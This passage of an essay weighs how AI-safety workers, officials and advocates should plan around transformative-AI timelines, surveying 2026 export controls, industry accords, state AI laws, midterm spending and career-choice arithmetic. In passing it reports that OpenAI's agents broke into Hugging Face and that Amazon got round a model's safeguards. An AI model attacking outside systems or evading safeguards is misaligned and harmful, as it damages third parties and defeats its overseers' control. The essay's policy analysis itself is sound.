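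The government lifted the controls 18 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for future releases. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Although this was only a request, OpenAI complied while objecting to the process. It had just seen the government freeze a rival's best products.

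Congress had passed the main export control law in 2018 with little thought of chatbots. The law fitted the problem badly, but it let officials act without waiting for new legislation. They acted because Amazon had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If that is true, the order singled out one company for a fault that its competitors shared. A rule based on nationality also has little to do with whether a model is safe, since American employees can misuse it or lose control of it too.

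The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of leading AI companies also relies on old law, namely rules against unfair and deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. In a short crisis, an official who already knows which old laws could cover a new danger, and where they would fail in court, may be more useful than one with a good draft of a new law.

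### Agreements that nobody can enforce

The White House accord of 29 September was quick to arrange because it created no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed a single page. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check independently, and have a board committee review the results (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

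The companies did accept deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. If they keep to this timetable, every company will have an outside auditor about three months after signing. The EU took almost that long to get from its first requests to its November questions.

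But the companies write the standards and hire the auditors, and the White House can do little under the accord if a company misses a deadline. The accord also includes no test that a model has to pass, so a company could satisfy every term and still train a model its own safety staff considered dangerous. The accord's main value may be in preparing for a later law that requires audit teams. Companies that already had such teams could obey the law more cheaply, and officials would have learned what the teams can see. But the accord could also delay that law by giving politicians a reason to wait.

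Plans for talks between the United States and China are at an even earlier stage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Each government published its own version of the announcement, and the American one calls the subject "super intelligence" while the Chinese one calls it AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

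Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should help the US and China share ways to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this. Without a written text, officials on either side would struggle to say what counts as breaking the promise.

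Even so, the warning channel is worth building early. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up their nuclear hotline, eight months after they had needed it in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI channel would need people on both sides who know whom to call, what to report and how to tell an accident from an attack. Before they could report an incident, they would have to hear about it from their own countries' companies.

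### Whether officials would become spectators

Delaney's view that American government policy matters on nearly all timelines is easy to accept for slow ones, since ten years would leave time for a law like the EU's and several elections. The view is harder to defend for a fast, software-driven takeoff, in which AI systems design better successors on chips an AI company already owns, and years of progress take months. The company would not need to build a factory, import anything or release a product, so none of the events that usually involve officials would happen.

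New legislation would probably come too late in such a world. A law proposed in January 2027 that took as long as the AI Act would give officials enforcement powers in April 2032. Almost 65 per cent of decision importance would still lie ahead then by Greenblatt's figures, or about 37 per cent with the multipliers from *Timelines to what?*. The law would be worth having on either calculation, but it would do nothing if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027 and the important decisions follow soon afterwards.

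Existing powers can be slow too. At the Commission's pace after the July attack, a six-month crunch time would be nearly over before formal proceedings began. This comparison is a little unfair because the Commission had only just received its powers, and nobody thought the attack threatened civilisation. The Commission might move much faster if somebody thought civilisation was at risk. But its strongest threat is to take a product off the European market, which matters less to a company that has stopped releasing its best models.

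The export order is the best evidence that officials would play an active part. It took effect quickly, applied to employees as well as customers, and made a leading company negotiate. Officials also have leverage because frontier labs need buildings, electricity and staff, and operate in a country with police and courts. Companies might even want the government to step in. If two of them agreed to slow down together, they could be accused of breaking competition law, and officials could remove that obstacle with a public assurance.

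All of this depends on officials knowing that something is happening. The American government acted in June after a company told it about a weakness, and the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers. During crunch time, the most important fact might be a number on a company's internal dashboard, such as the share of research that AI does without help. Anthropic published such a figure voluntarily in September, but it could stop doing so. I would therefore prioritize requiring companies to report automated AI research, and having a few officials who can understand the reports, over most new powers to punish. A reporting requirement is a smaller demand than a licensing system and would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives.

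The timeline also affects which officials matter. In the November elections Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk. That helps people who are preparing legislation. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so if the important decisions come before then, the officials with the most influence are probably those in his administration or trusted by it. A newcomer who needs four years to reach a senior post should plan for a later president.

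### What would raise officials' influence late

Emergency powers would help most if governments adapted them to AI beforehand. America's Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industrial production and collect information from companies. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require companies to report on how they trained and tested the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act gives much clearer authority to speed up production than to stop it, so a president could more easily use it to get chips to a favoured lab than to halt a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broad economic powers in an emergency, but only if the threat comes substantially from abroad, so it is poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous model built in California.

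Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is broader. Ministers can make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. The government chose not to use the Act even for Covid-19. It would give ministers little control over a model being trained in another country.

A law giving officials power over AI could specify which events trigger the power, which official decides to use it, and the most that official may order, such as a two-week halt to one training run. The power should have a short time limit, and a court or legislature should review its use, because a law that lets a few people take control of the most powerful AI systems would also help anyone planning a coup. Officials could then practise using the power. Exercises could reveal problems that are easy to fix before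 a crisis, such as a duty officer not having a data centre's telephone number.

Controls on chips will be useful as transformative AI approaches only if officials have prepared. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and allows some, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. Licensing can slow new shipments, but a software-driven takeoff would use chips that are already running. To control the use of those chips, officials would need to know where the large clusters are, be able to inspect them, and have the legal right to make an operator shut one down. A register of clusters could take years to set up, but officials could then use it to locate a cluster in minutes.

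A state-run project would change officials' position most. If the government took over the leading lab or built a rival to it, some officials would become insiders. There might be very few of them, chosen for the president's trust and their security clearances, which can take many months to obtain. Other officials could lose influence. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office would have no authority over a military project, even if it had spent years learning to inspect commercial ones.

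## Advocates: preparing proposals and using moments of public attention

Officials can use only the powers that legislators have given them, and legislators seldom create new ones unless somebody has been asking for them. Advocates try to change what the public, legislators or companies demand. They might draft a bill and look for a sponsor, collect signatures for an open letter, or campaign for a candidate who favours regulation. Advocates have to prepare proposals before they know when the public will become alarmed, because a good draft can take years to write and the alarm that gets it passed may last only weeks.

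### How a policy window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows in the 1980s, after studying why the American government took up some issues and ignored others. He distinguished three "streams" that develop mostly independently. The problem stream consists of the issues people think need government action, and a disaster or a newspaper investigation can change it suddenly. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists write, criticise and revise, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the views of whoever holds office. A window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide.

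Advocates can't control when accidents happen and have only modest influence over elections, but they have much more control over their proposals. In quiet years they can draft a bill, have lawyers check it and find out who will oppose it. In a crisis they have to persuade busy politicians that the bill would help with the problem in the news. However, Kingdon's theory explains old laws better than it predicts new ones, because a policy window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed.

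### Two years from draft to duty

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047. Its final version would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He asked a group of experts what the state should do instead.

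Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener had tailored to win his support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The law requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also creates a channel for reporting safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties that the attorney general can enforce (California Governor's Office, 2025).

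Wiener gave up the release ban and the shutdown requirement to get this. An earlier draft of SB 53 still included yearly audits, but the signed law doesn't, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must make the detailed disclosures.

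The last stage was fast. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July 2025, a few weeks after Newsom's experts had reported, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Few advocates could start from nothing and have binding rules in force within six months, but Wiener's allies had already spent more than a year arguing over definitions and thresholds, and they had learned from the veto what the governor would not accept.

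New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. State assemblyman Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025. The version that passed in June would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Companies must still report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (WYSU, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after Bores introduced it.

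Illinois then adopted the audits that California had dropped. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, largely copies SB 53 but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the company must publish a summary of the findings. The law also covers risks from using models inside the company, which would matter most if a lab stopped releasing its best systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

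California considered a different approach to audits. In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the contents of a bill about occupational therapy with a proposal on AI (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2025). It offered developers immunity from civil lawsuits if a private body certified their models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill instead offered certified developers a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could challenge in court (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill then stalled. Fathom, the organisation behind it, told Axios that it would return with a refined version in 2026 (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025).

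The refined version did much better. The state Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026 and approved the final text by 39 to 0 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between the two votes, and McNerney mentioned new evidence of danger from AI agents when Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. The attack may have helped win over the seven opponents, but so may changes to the text, which by July only allowed a court to consider an audit.

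The final law is also voluntary. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a framework, starting on 1 January 2027, for approving independent organisations that assess AI systems. A companion law, Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. An earlier text recorded by Plural Policy required an enrolment process for auditors by January 2027, but the version CalMatters summarises allows until January 2029.

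| Bill | Outcome | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Compulsory every year |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | In a draft, but not in the law |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Pritzker signed it in July 2026 | Compulsory every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Newsom signed them in September 2026 | Voluntary |

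The committee's staff suggest that proposals for audits kept failing in California because nobody had settled who could do the audits or what standards they should use. Business groups had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They had an interest in saying so, but they also showed advocates that an auditing profession needed to be built. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards more compulsory audits. Illinois needs an auditing profession sooner than California does, because its audits are already compulsory.

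Binding duties therefore took effect about two years after the first draft (23 months from SB 1047 to the start of SB 53, and 22 months in New York). On that schedule, a bill begun in January 2027 would bind companies from about the start of 2029. By Greenblatt's figures, 85 per cent of decision importance would still lie ahead, or 56 per cent with the multipliers from *Timelines to what?*, which give early years extra weight. If a finished draft shortened the process to one year, those shares would rise to about 92 and 78 per cent, so having a draft ready makes a much bigger difference if the multipliers are right. Even the faster bill would come too late to shape the first decisions if Lifland and colleagues are right that these come in 2027.

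### Calls to pause in 2023 and 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

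No lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the company may have come close to doing what the letter asked, though for its own reasons. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

The letter had plenty of public attention because millions of people had just tried ChatGPT, but it lacked a practical proposal. Nobody outside the labs could check what they were training, no American official had clear authority to order a halt, and no legislature had a bill ready to create that authority. The letter may still have made politicians familiar with the idea of a pause, but ChatGPT and other scientists' warnings that spring did too.

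In 2026 Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, as their employees' petition had done, and OpenAI twice suspended some of its training. By then its agents had broken into a real company, so OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, whereas a company that paused in 2023 would have been responding to a warning.

Anthropic had changed its position before the attack, so the attack can't explain everything. In 2024 the company wanted industry, government and academics to develop outside testing gradually. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, Amodei argued that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had commercial reasons to want this, since a rule for everyone stops rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping tests. Years of advocacy may also have helped, but nobody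 has separated its effect from the effects of better models and growing public concern.

The calls of 2026 did not lead to the pause proposed in the 2023 letter either. OpenAI soon resumed training each time, and the companies never agreed to a joint pause. Advocates found it easier to win commitments on outside access and audits, which companies could accept without stopping work.

### What voters say about AI

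Polls have found broad support for regulation, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In September 2025, Gallup reported that 80 per cent of American adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The word "maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist, and slower development is the only drawback the question mentions. The figure probably overstates support for any particular bill, because the bill's opponents would talk about jobs, prices and China.

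People are less negative about AI in their own lives than about its effect on society. In a Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters on 14–17 November 2025, 50 per cent called AI good for their daily lives, but 37 per cent called it good for society. Fifty-eight per cent expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, while 10 per cent expected the reverse.

In the US midterms of 3 November 2026, about six in ten voters said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, according to a survey of more than 100,000 voters reported in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). The NBC exit poll put the share at two-thirds, but the two results are not independent because NBC helped commission the larger survey.

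Far fewer people voted on the issue. About a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, compared with about half for high prices. NBC's question about the country's most important problem doesn't measure how many people would have chosen AI, because AI was not among the six answers listed in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

Data centres were a stronger issue than AI in general. They were a major factor for more than half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). CBS had found earlier in the year that people worried about the environment and local resources. A person who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill isn't necessarily asking for an audit of the models inside it. An advocate could win her support for an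 audit too, but would have to explain how the two issues are connected.

### Money and candidates in November 2026

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter regulation. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's fundraising arm had raised, so the fight was partly between two AI companies.

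*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Neither network took many risks in November. An analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that shortly before election day only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

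The most expensive fight was over Bores, who wrote New York's law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. The result could frighten legislators thinking of sponsoring a similar bill, but it is weak evidence that money decided the race, because the side that spent less won. The campaign also led OpenAI employees to pressure Brockman, who then cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

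Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats in November with help from Public First. In South Carolina, industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state Trump had won by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Democrats who campaigned against data centres won major races in Texas and Ohio.

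These results do not show that voters support AI safety. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Some Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Much of the advertising avoided the subject of AI, so voters who liked it were not expressing a view on the issue. ArcaMax (2026) describes two such advertisements paid for with AI money, one quoting Trump's praise of a Utah congresswoman and the other about an Oregon congresswoman's fight with drug companies.

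Donations may buy influence over legislators after the election, but the early signs are mixed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. However, Leading the Future's supporters mostly need to prevent laws, which is easier than passing them. A federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a few friendly senators may be enough to block or dilute it. Advocates of regulation therefore need a broad coalition that includes Republicans.

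### Starting early or waiting for an audience

Advocates who start early have time to try again after a defeat. SB 1047 failed, but its supporters began the next session with a tested text and a clear idea of the governor's objections, and legislators in two other states could borrow from the result. Starting early also lets advocates influence a bill's details. In July 2026, the advocacy group Encode offered to support SB 813 if the legislature, as well as the governor, could appoint members of a proposed standards commission. McNerney agreed to give the legislature two of the appointments. A group that got involved after the final votes on 30 August would have been too late to negotiate such a change.

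The main danger of campaigning early is that AI safety becomes one party's cause. There was little sign of this in November 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later, most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, and some Democrats described their victory as a mandate to take on the technology companies. Most Republican voters also opposed local data centres, so the division is far from complete. But advocates who help Democrats campaign on AI may lose the support of Republican senators they need in Washington, even if they gain votes in California.

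Early campaigners also risk being ignored later if the disaster they warn about doesn't come. Polling from before and after the 2023 letter provides some reassurance. Pew found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in late 2022 and 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. The share was still about half in 2025, after more than two years without a catastrophe. The risk is greater for an advocate who names a year. Someone who tells legislators that they must act before 2028 will find it harder to get a meeting in 2029, even if the danger has grown.

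Advocates who start campaigning late find people ready to listen but may have no time to change the law. The Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, and California's legislature finished its work for the year at the end of August. An advocate who spent September drafting a bill in response would have had to wait for the new session in December to introduce it, and the law would normally take effect in January 2028, almost eighteen months after the attack. Bills already moving through the legislature, like SB 813, could benefit from the alarm within weeks.

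Someone who starts late should therefore ask for things that need no new law. A company can give evaluators more access, publish what share of its research is done by AI, or stop a training run, and an official can use powers they already have. These requests can succeed in days or weeks, but companies can reverse voluntary concessions once attention moves elsewhere. A late campaign achieves more if someone has already drafted a law that would make the concession permanent.

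Advocates who expect transformative AI within a year or two may get a binding rule fastest by copying an existing one. Illinois has already written an audit requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic support, and both companies would find it awkward to oppose the same text in another state. Using identical text would also weaken one of the industry's best objections to state laws, that companies would have to obey dozens of conflicting rules.

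## How to choose a role and when to change it

The six roles differ in how long they take to enter and how long the work takes to have an effect. Anyone choosing between them needs both figures, so the table gives planning ranges for someone deciding at the end of 2026. Several of these ranges are judgements.

| Role | Lag | Time needed to enter | Likely period of greatest influence | What would shift it |
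|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field-builder | About two years with junior researchers, under a year with experienced people | Months for someone who can manage people and knows the field | Now, until two or three years before the decisions | Faster hiring, or AI taking over junior research |
| Outside researcher | Weeks for an evaluator inside a lab, often years at a university | Months with research experience, one to two years without | Early for slow research, late for evaluators with access | Labs granting or withdrawing access |
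| Funder | Weeks to approve a grant, then months or years of work | None for a donor, months for a new grantmaking team | Early, unless late money can buy AI labour | Cheap AI research, or large new donors |
| Lab employee | Weeks for monitoring and tests | Up to three years for a newcomer to have an effect | While the company still needs people for much of its research | Automation, secrecy and competition |
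| Official | Days with existing powers, up to five years for a new law | Three to ten months, and several years to become senior | Whenever officials have usable powers and know what companies are doing | Reporting duties, emergency powers and elections |
| Advocate | Weeks for a voluntary promise, about two years for a state law | Weeks or months with political or press experience | Early for drafting, then just after an incident | An accident, or a finished bill |

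A reader of Delaney's essay suggested rating every kind of work in every period, to find roles that do well no matter when transformative AI arrives. Few roles would, based on the figures above. The best candidate is probably testing models for an established evaluator or a government institute, because the results can matter within weeks and the skill stays useful if transformative AI comes late.

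### A worked comparison

Suppose two people are choosing between working at a frontier lab and field-building. One is a newcomer who would have to join the lab, and the other already has influence there. The effect sizes below are invented. The calculation multiplies each one by its period's weight, first using the leverage-adjusted weights and then using Greenblatt's original shares of decision importance.

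| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Total, adjusted | Total, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted weight | 44 | 24 | 19 | 13 | | |
| Unadjusted weight | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | | |
| Newcomer joins the lab | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 99.5 | 115 |
| Insider stays at the lab | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 143.5 | 130 |
| Either builds the field | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 113.2 | 162 |

The newcomer's adjusted total, for example, is 0.5 × 44 + 1.5 × 24 + 1.5 × 19 + 1 × 13 = 99.5. She does better as a field-builder with either set of weights. The insider should stay at the lab if the weights are adjusted and leave if they are not.

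The insider and the newcomer get different answers because of the years before 2029. In those years, the insider achieves 1.2 more at the lab than she would as a field-builder, which is worth 52.8 points with the adjusted weights and 18 without. Field-building overtakes the lab after 2032, and its later advantage is worth 22.5 points with the adjusted weights and 50 without. The newcomer would gain the same later advantage from field-building, but would give up an early lead of only 0.2, worth at most 8.8 points.

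If the years after 2036 keep their multiplier of one third, the insider should stay whenever early work has more than about 1.3 times the usual leverage. For the newcomer to prefer the lab, early work would need almost 8 times the usual leverage.

Field-building is the newcomer's best choice with or without the adjusted weights, but this result assumes that recruits will still be useful after 2036, which is a guess. If AI does most of their work by then and field-building's score for those years falls from 2 to 0.5, its total is 93.7 with the adjusted weights and 102 without them. The lab is then the better choice for the newcomer in both cases.

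The insider's row relies just as heavily on an uncertain assumption, that she keeps her influence until after 2036. Automation could remove most of it years earlier. If her effect fell to 0.5 from 2033 onward, her adjusted total would drop from 143.5 to 118, only just above field-building. She would also probably be a better mentor than the newcomer, so using the same field-building row for both understates how much she could achieve in that role.

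The calculation also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the insider stays until the end of 2028 and then becomes a field-builder, with an effect that starts at 0.3 and grows as before, she would total 127.7 with the adjusted weights and 140 with the unadjusted ones. This is not her best plan under either set of weights, but it falls at most 22 points short of the best, compared with 30 for leaving now and 32 for staying throughout. If she thinks the two sets are equally likely to be right, the three plans average between 134 and 138, which is effectively a tie, so she can reasonably choose the work she is better at.

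Finally, the newcomer may not get the lab job. Rejection would set her back only a little, because an application takes days and she can continue other work while she waits. She can apply for both roles before deciding which is better.

### How long it takes to get in

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd said that people without a background in AI could get into operations, communications or policy work within a couple of months. Becoming influential takes much longer. He guessed that someone who had spent ten years rising to an important government post might be able to help 10 to 100 times as much as a new graduate.

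The American government publishes enough figures to estimate roughly how long it takes to get a job there. Hiring took 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year, and *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), from the federal personnel office (OPM), sets a target of 80. Some posts also require a security clearance. A Top Secret clearance takes an average of 205 days across government, according to Jones in *DCSA Processing Times*. The latest average for contractors is 243 days, which ClearanceJobs divides into 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

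A candidate who had to wait to be hired and then to get a Top Secret clearance would need about ten months. About 80 per cent of workers can start sooner, on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), though only around half of agencies supplied data. Someone who has already passed the checks can move within the Department of War in about two days. In a six-month crunch time, an official with a clearance could change posts in the first week, while an outsider who applied on the first day might still be waiting at the end.

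Promotion takes even longer. The federal civil service has long required most employees to spend at least a year in each grade before moving up. Someone hired at GS-9, a common grade for people with a master's degree, would therefore need at least five years to reach GS-15, the top of the ordinary scale. If she applied in January 2027 and started that November, she would reach it in November 2032 at the earliest. About 61 per cent of decision importance would then remain by Greenblatt's figures, or 33 per cent with the adjusted weights. Political appointees and experts hired directly into senior posts can skip most of this process.

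Government careers have also become less predictable. WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026) reports that the US government is recruiting again after losing more than 300,000 workers in 2025. The departures may have opened posts for newcomers, but they make it riskier to plan on ten uninterrupted years in government.

Getting hired at a lab or other AI safety organisation depends heavily on whom a candidate has worked with. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* found that having worked directly with someone, or having a strong reference from a trusted colleague, counts for more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. A candidate whom nobody at a lab knows should therefore allow time to earn such a reference. Suppose she needs to start at the lab by the beginning of 2028 to influence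 a decision in 2031. If a joint project and the hiring process together take six months, she should begin the project by July 2027.

Training delays the point at which someone can help, but it can still be worthwhile. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd advises people to plan for the years in which they could have most impact, probably at least the next five to ten. He says that a year of training that makes someone 20 per cent more productive makes up for the lost time in roughly four or five years. This is slightly too optimistic, because making up for the lost year takes five years of work at the higher rate, so the person breaks even six years after starting the training. To break even within five years of starting, the training has to raise productivity by 25 per cent, because 4 × 1.25 = 5.

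The table combines Todd's guess about seniority with the adjusted weights. If the weights are spread evenly within each period, a year of work is worth 22 points before 2029, 6 points in 2029–32 and 4.75 points in 2033–36. The table multiplies these values by a person's ability at the midpoint of each period, with ability starting at 1 in January 2027.

| Growth in ability over ten years | Value of a year around 2028 | Around 2031 | Around 2035 |
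|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Tenfold | 28 | 15 | 30 |
| Hundredfold | 35 | 38 | 189 |

An established official whose ability has stopped growing should concentrate on the next two years. For a graduate whose ability will grow tenfold, a year in the mid-2030s is worth about as much as one now, even with weights that strongly favour early work. Todd similarly advises that established people can focus on short timelines and that younger people should usually give more attention to medium ones. But the lower rows assume that seniority will be as valuable in 2035 as it is today. A graduate who spends ten years rising through an agency gains little if officials there have lost their influence to a secret project.

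### How the roles depend on each other

One person's effect can depend on what others do, which the comparison between the lab and field-building leaves out. A lab employee with permission to install a safeguard still needs one that works, and she may have no time to invent it. Redwood Research, for example, developed AI control outside the labs before it reached them.

Suppose that every safeguard takes one person a year to develop outside a lab and another person a year to install inside one. Twenty people divided equally would produce ten working safeguards a year. If six of the outsiders moved to labs, only four people would be developing safeguards for sixteen to install, and the total would fall to four a year. Adding another outsider would then produce one more safeguard a year, while adding another insider would produce none, however close transformative AI was.

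Officials similarly depend on evaluators. The EU's AI Office, for example, learned of some of the summer's incidents from the press. An evaluator working inside a company could tell officials what to ask for, if its contract allowed this. Evaluators need the company's permission until officials give them a legal right of access, and officials can seldom do that until advocates have helped to pass a law.

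All of them need recruits. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the Todd interview, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, the existing list would take about 4 to 7.5 years. A donor could pay for more of the work, but only if METR can find people to do it and someone to supervise them.

When choosing a role, it helps to ask people in neighbouring roles what is holding up their work. If three lab employees say they have more safety techniques than they can implement, a researcher with an offer from a lab should probably take it. If they say that nothing they have tried works, she may contribute more outside the lab.

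### Why a community should spread its people across dates

One person can rarely prepare well for both 2028 and 2040, but a community of a thousand people can and should, because each additional person working towards the same date tends to add less than the last.

If doubling the number of people on a problem halves the value of adding another, as assumed for research topics, it is best to divide people in proportion to the weights. With the adjusted weights, 440 of the thousand would work on decisions made before 2029 and 560 on later ones. With the unadjusted weights, only 150 would work on the early decisions.

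Now suppose 800 people already work on the early decisions and 200 on the later ones. The value of adding one more person is proportional to 44/800, or 0.055, for the early decisions and 56/200, or 0.28, for the later ones. She would do about five times as much good by working on the later decisions, even though she accepts weights that favour early years. If only 100 people worked on the early decisions, she would do more good there.

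Some people can switch to preparing for a different arrival date more easily than others. Forethought points out that direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that could turn to other problems if transformative AI comes later. But some preparation for later dates has to start now. Politicians elected to state office now may hold national office in ten years, and a strong AI safety community in China would probably take a long time to build. If everyone prepared first for transformative AI arriving in 2028, these projects would start two years late.

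Spreading people across roles suited to different timelines also protects the community from a shared mistake. People who trust the same few forecasters will tend to be wrong together, and if everyone had prepared for the same date, nobody would be ready if transformative AI arrived earlier or later.

### Common mistakes and how to notice them

People who plan for a single date usually can't say what they would do if transformative AI came five years earlier or later. They may also spend as if the date were certain. Someone who has spent all her savings and cut ties with her former profession because she expects everything to change by 2028 will have fewer options in 2029. A doctoral student makes the opposite mistake, counting on a late date, if her plan produces nothing useful before she graduates.

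Waiting for certainty is hard to notice because it can feel like careful research. A person who has read every new forecast for a year and applied for nothing is probably waiting for certainty that the next forecast is unlikely to provide. Taking a reversible step is often a better way to learn. *Timelines to what?* describes its author's four-year leave of absence from a master's degree, which kept open the option of returning, though the author now doubts that it will be needed.

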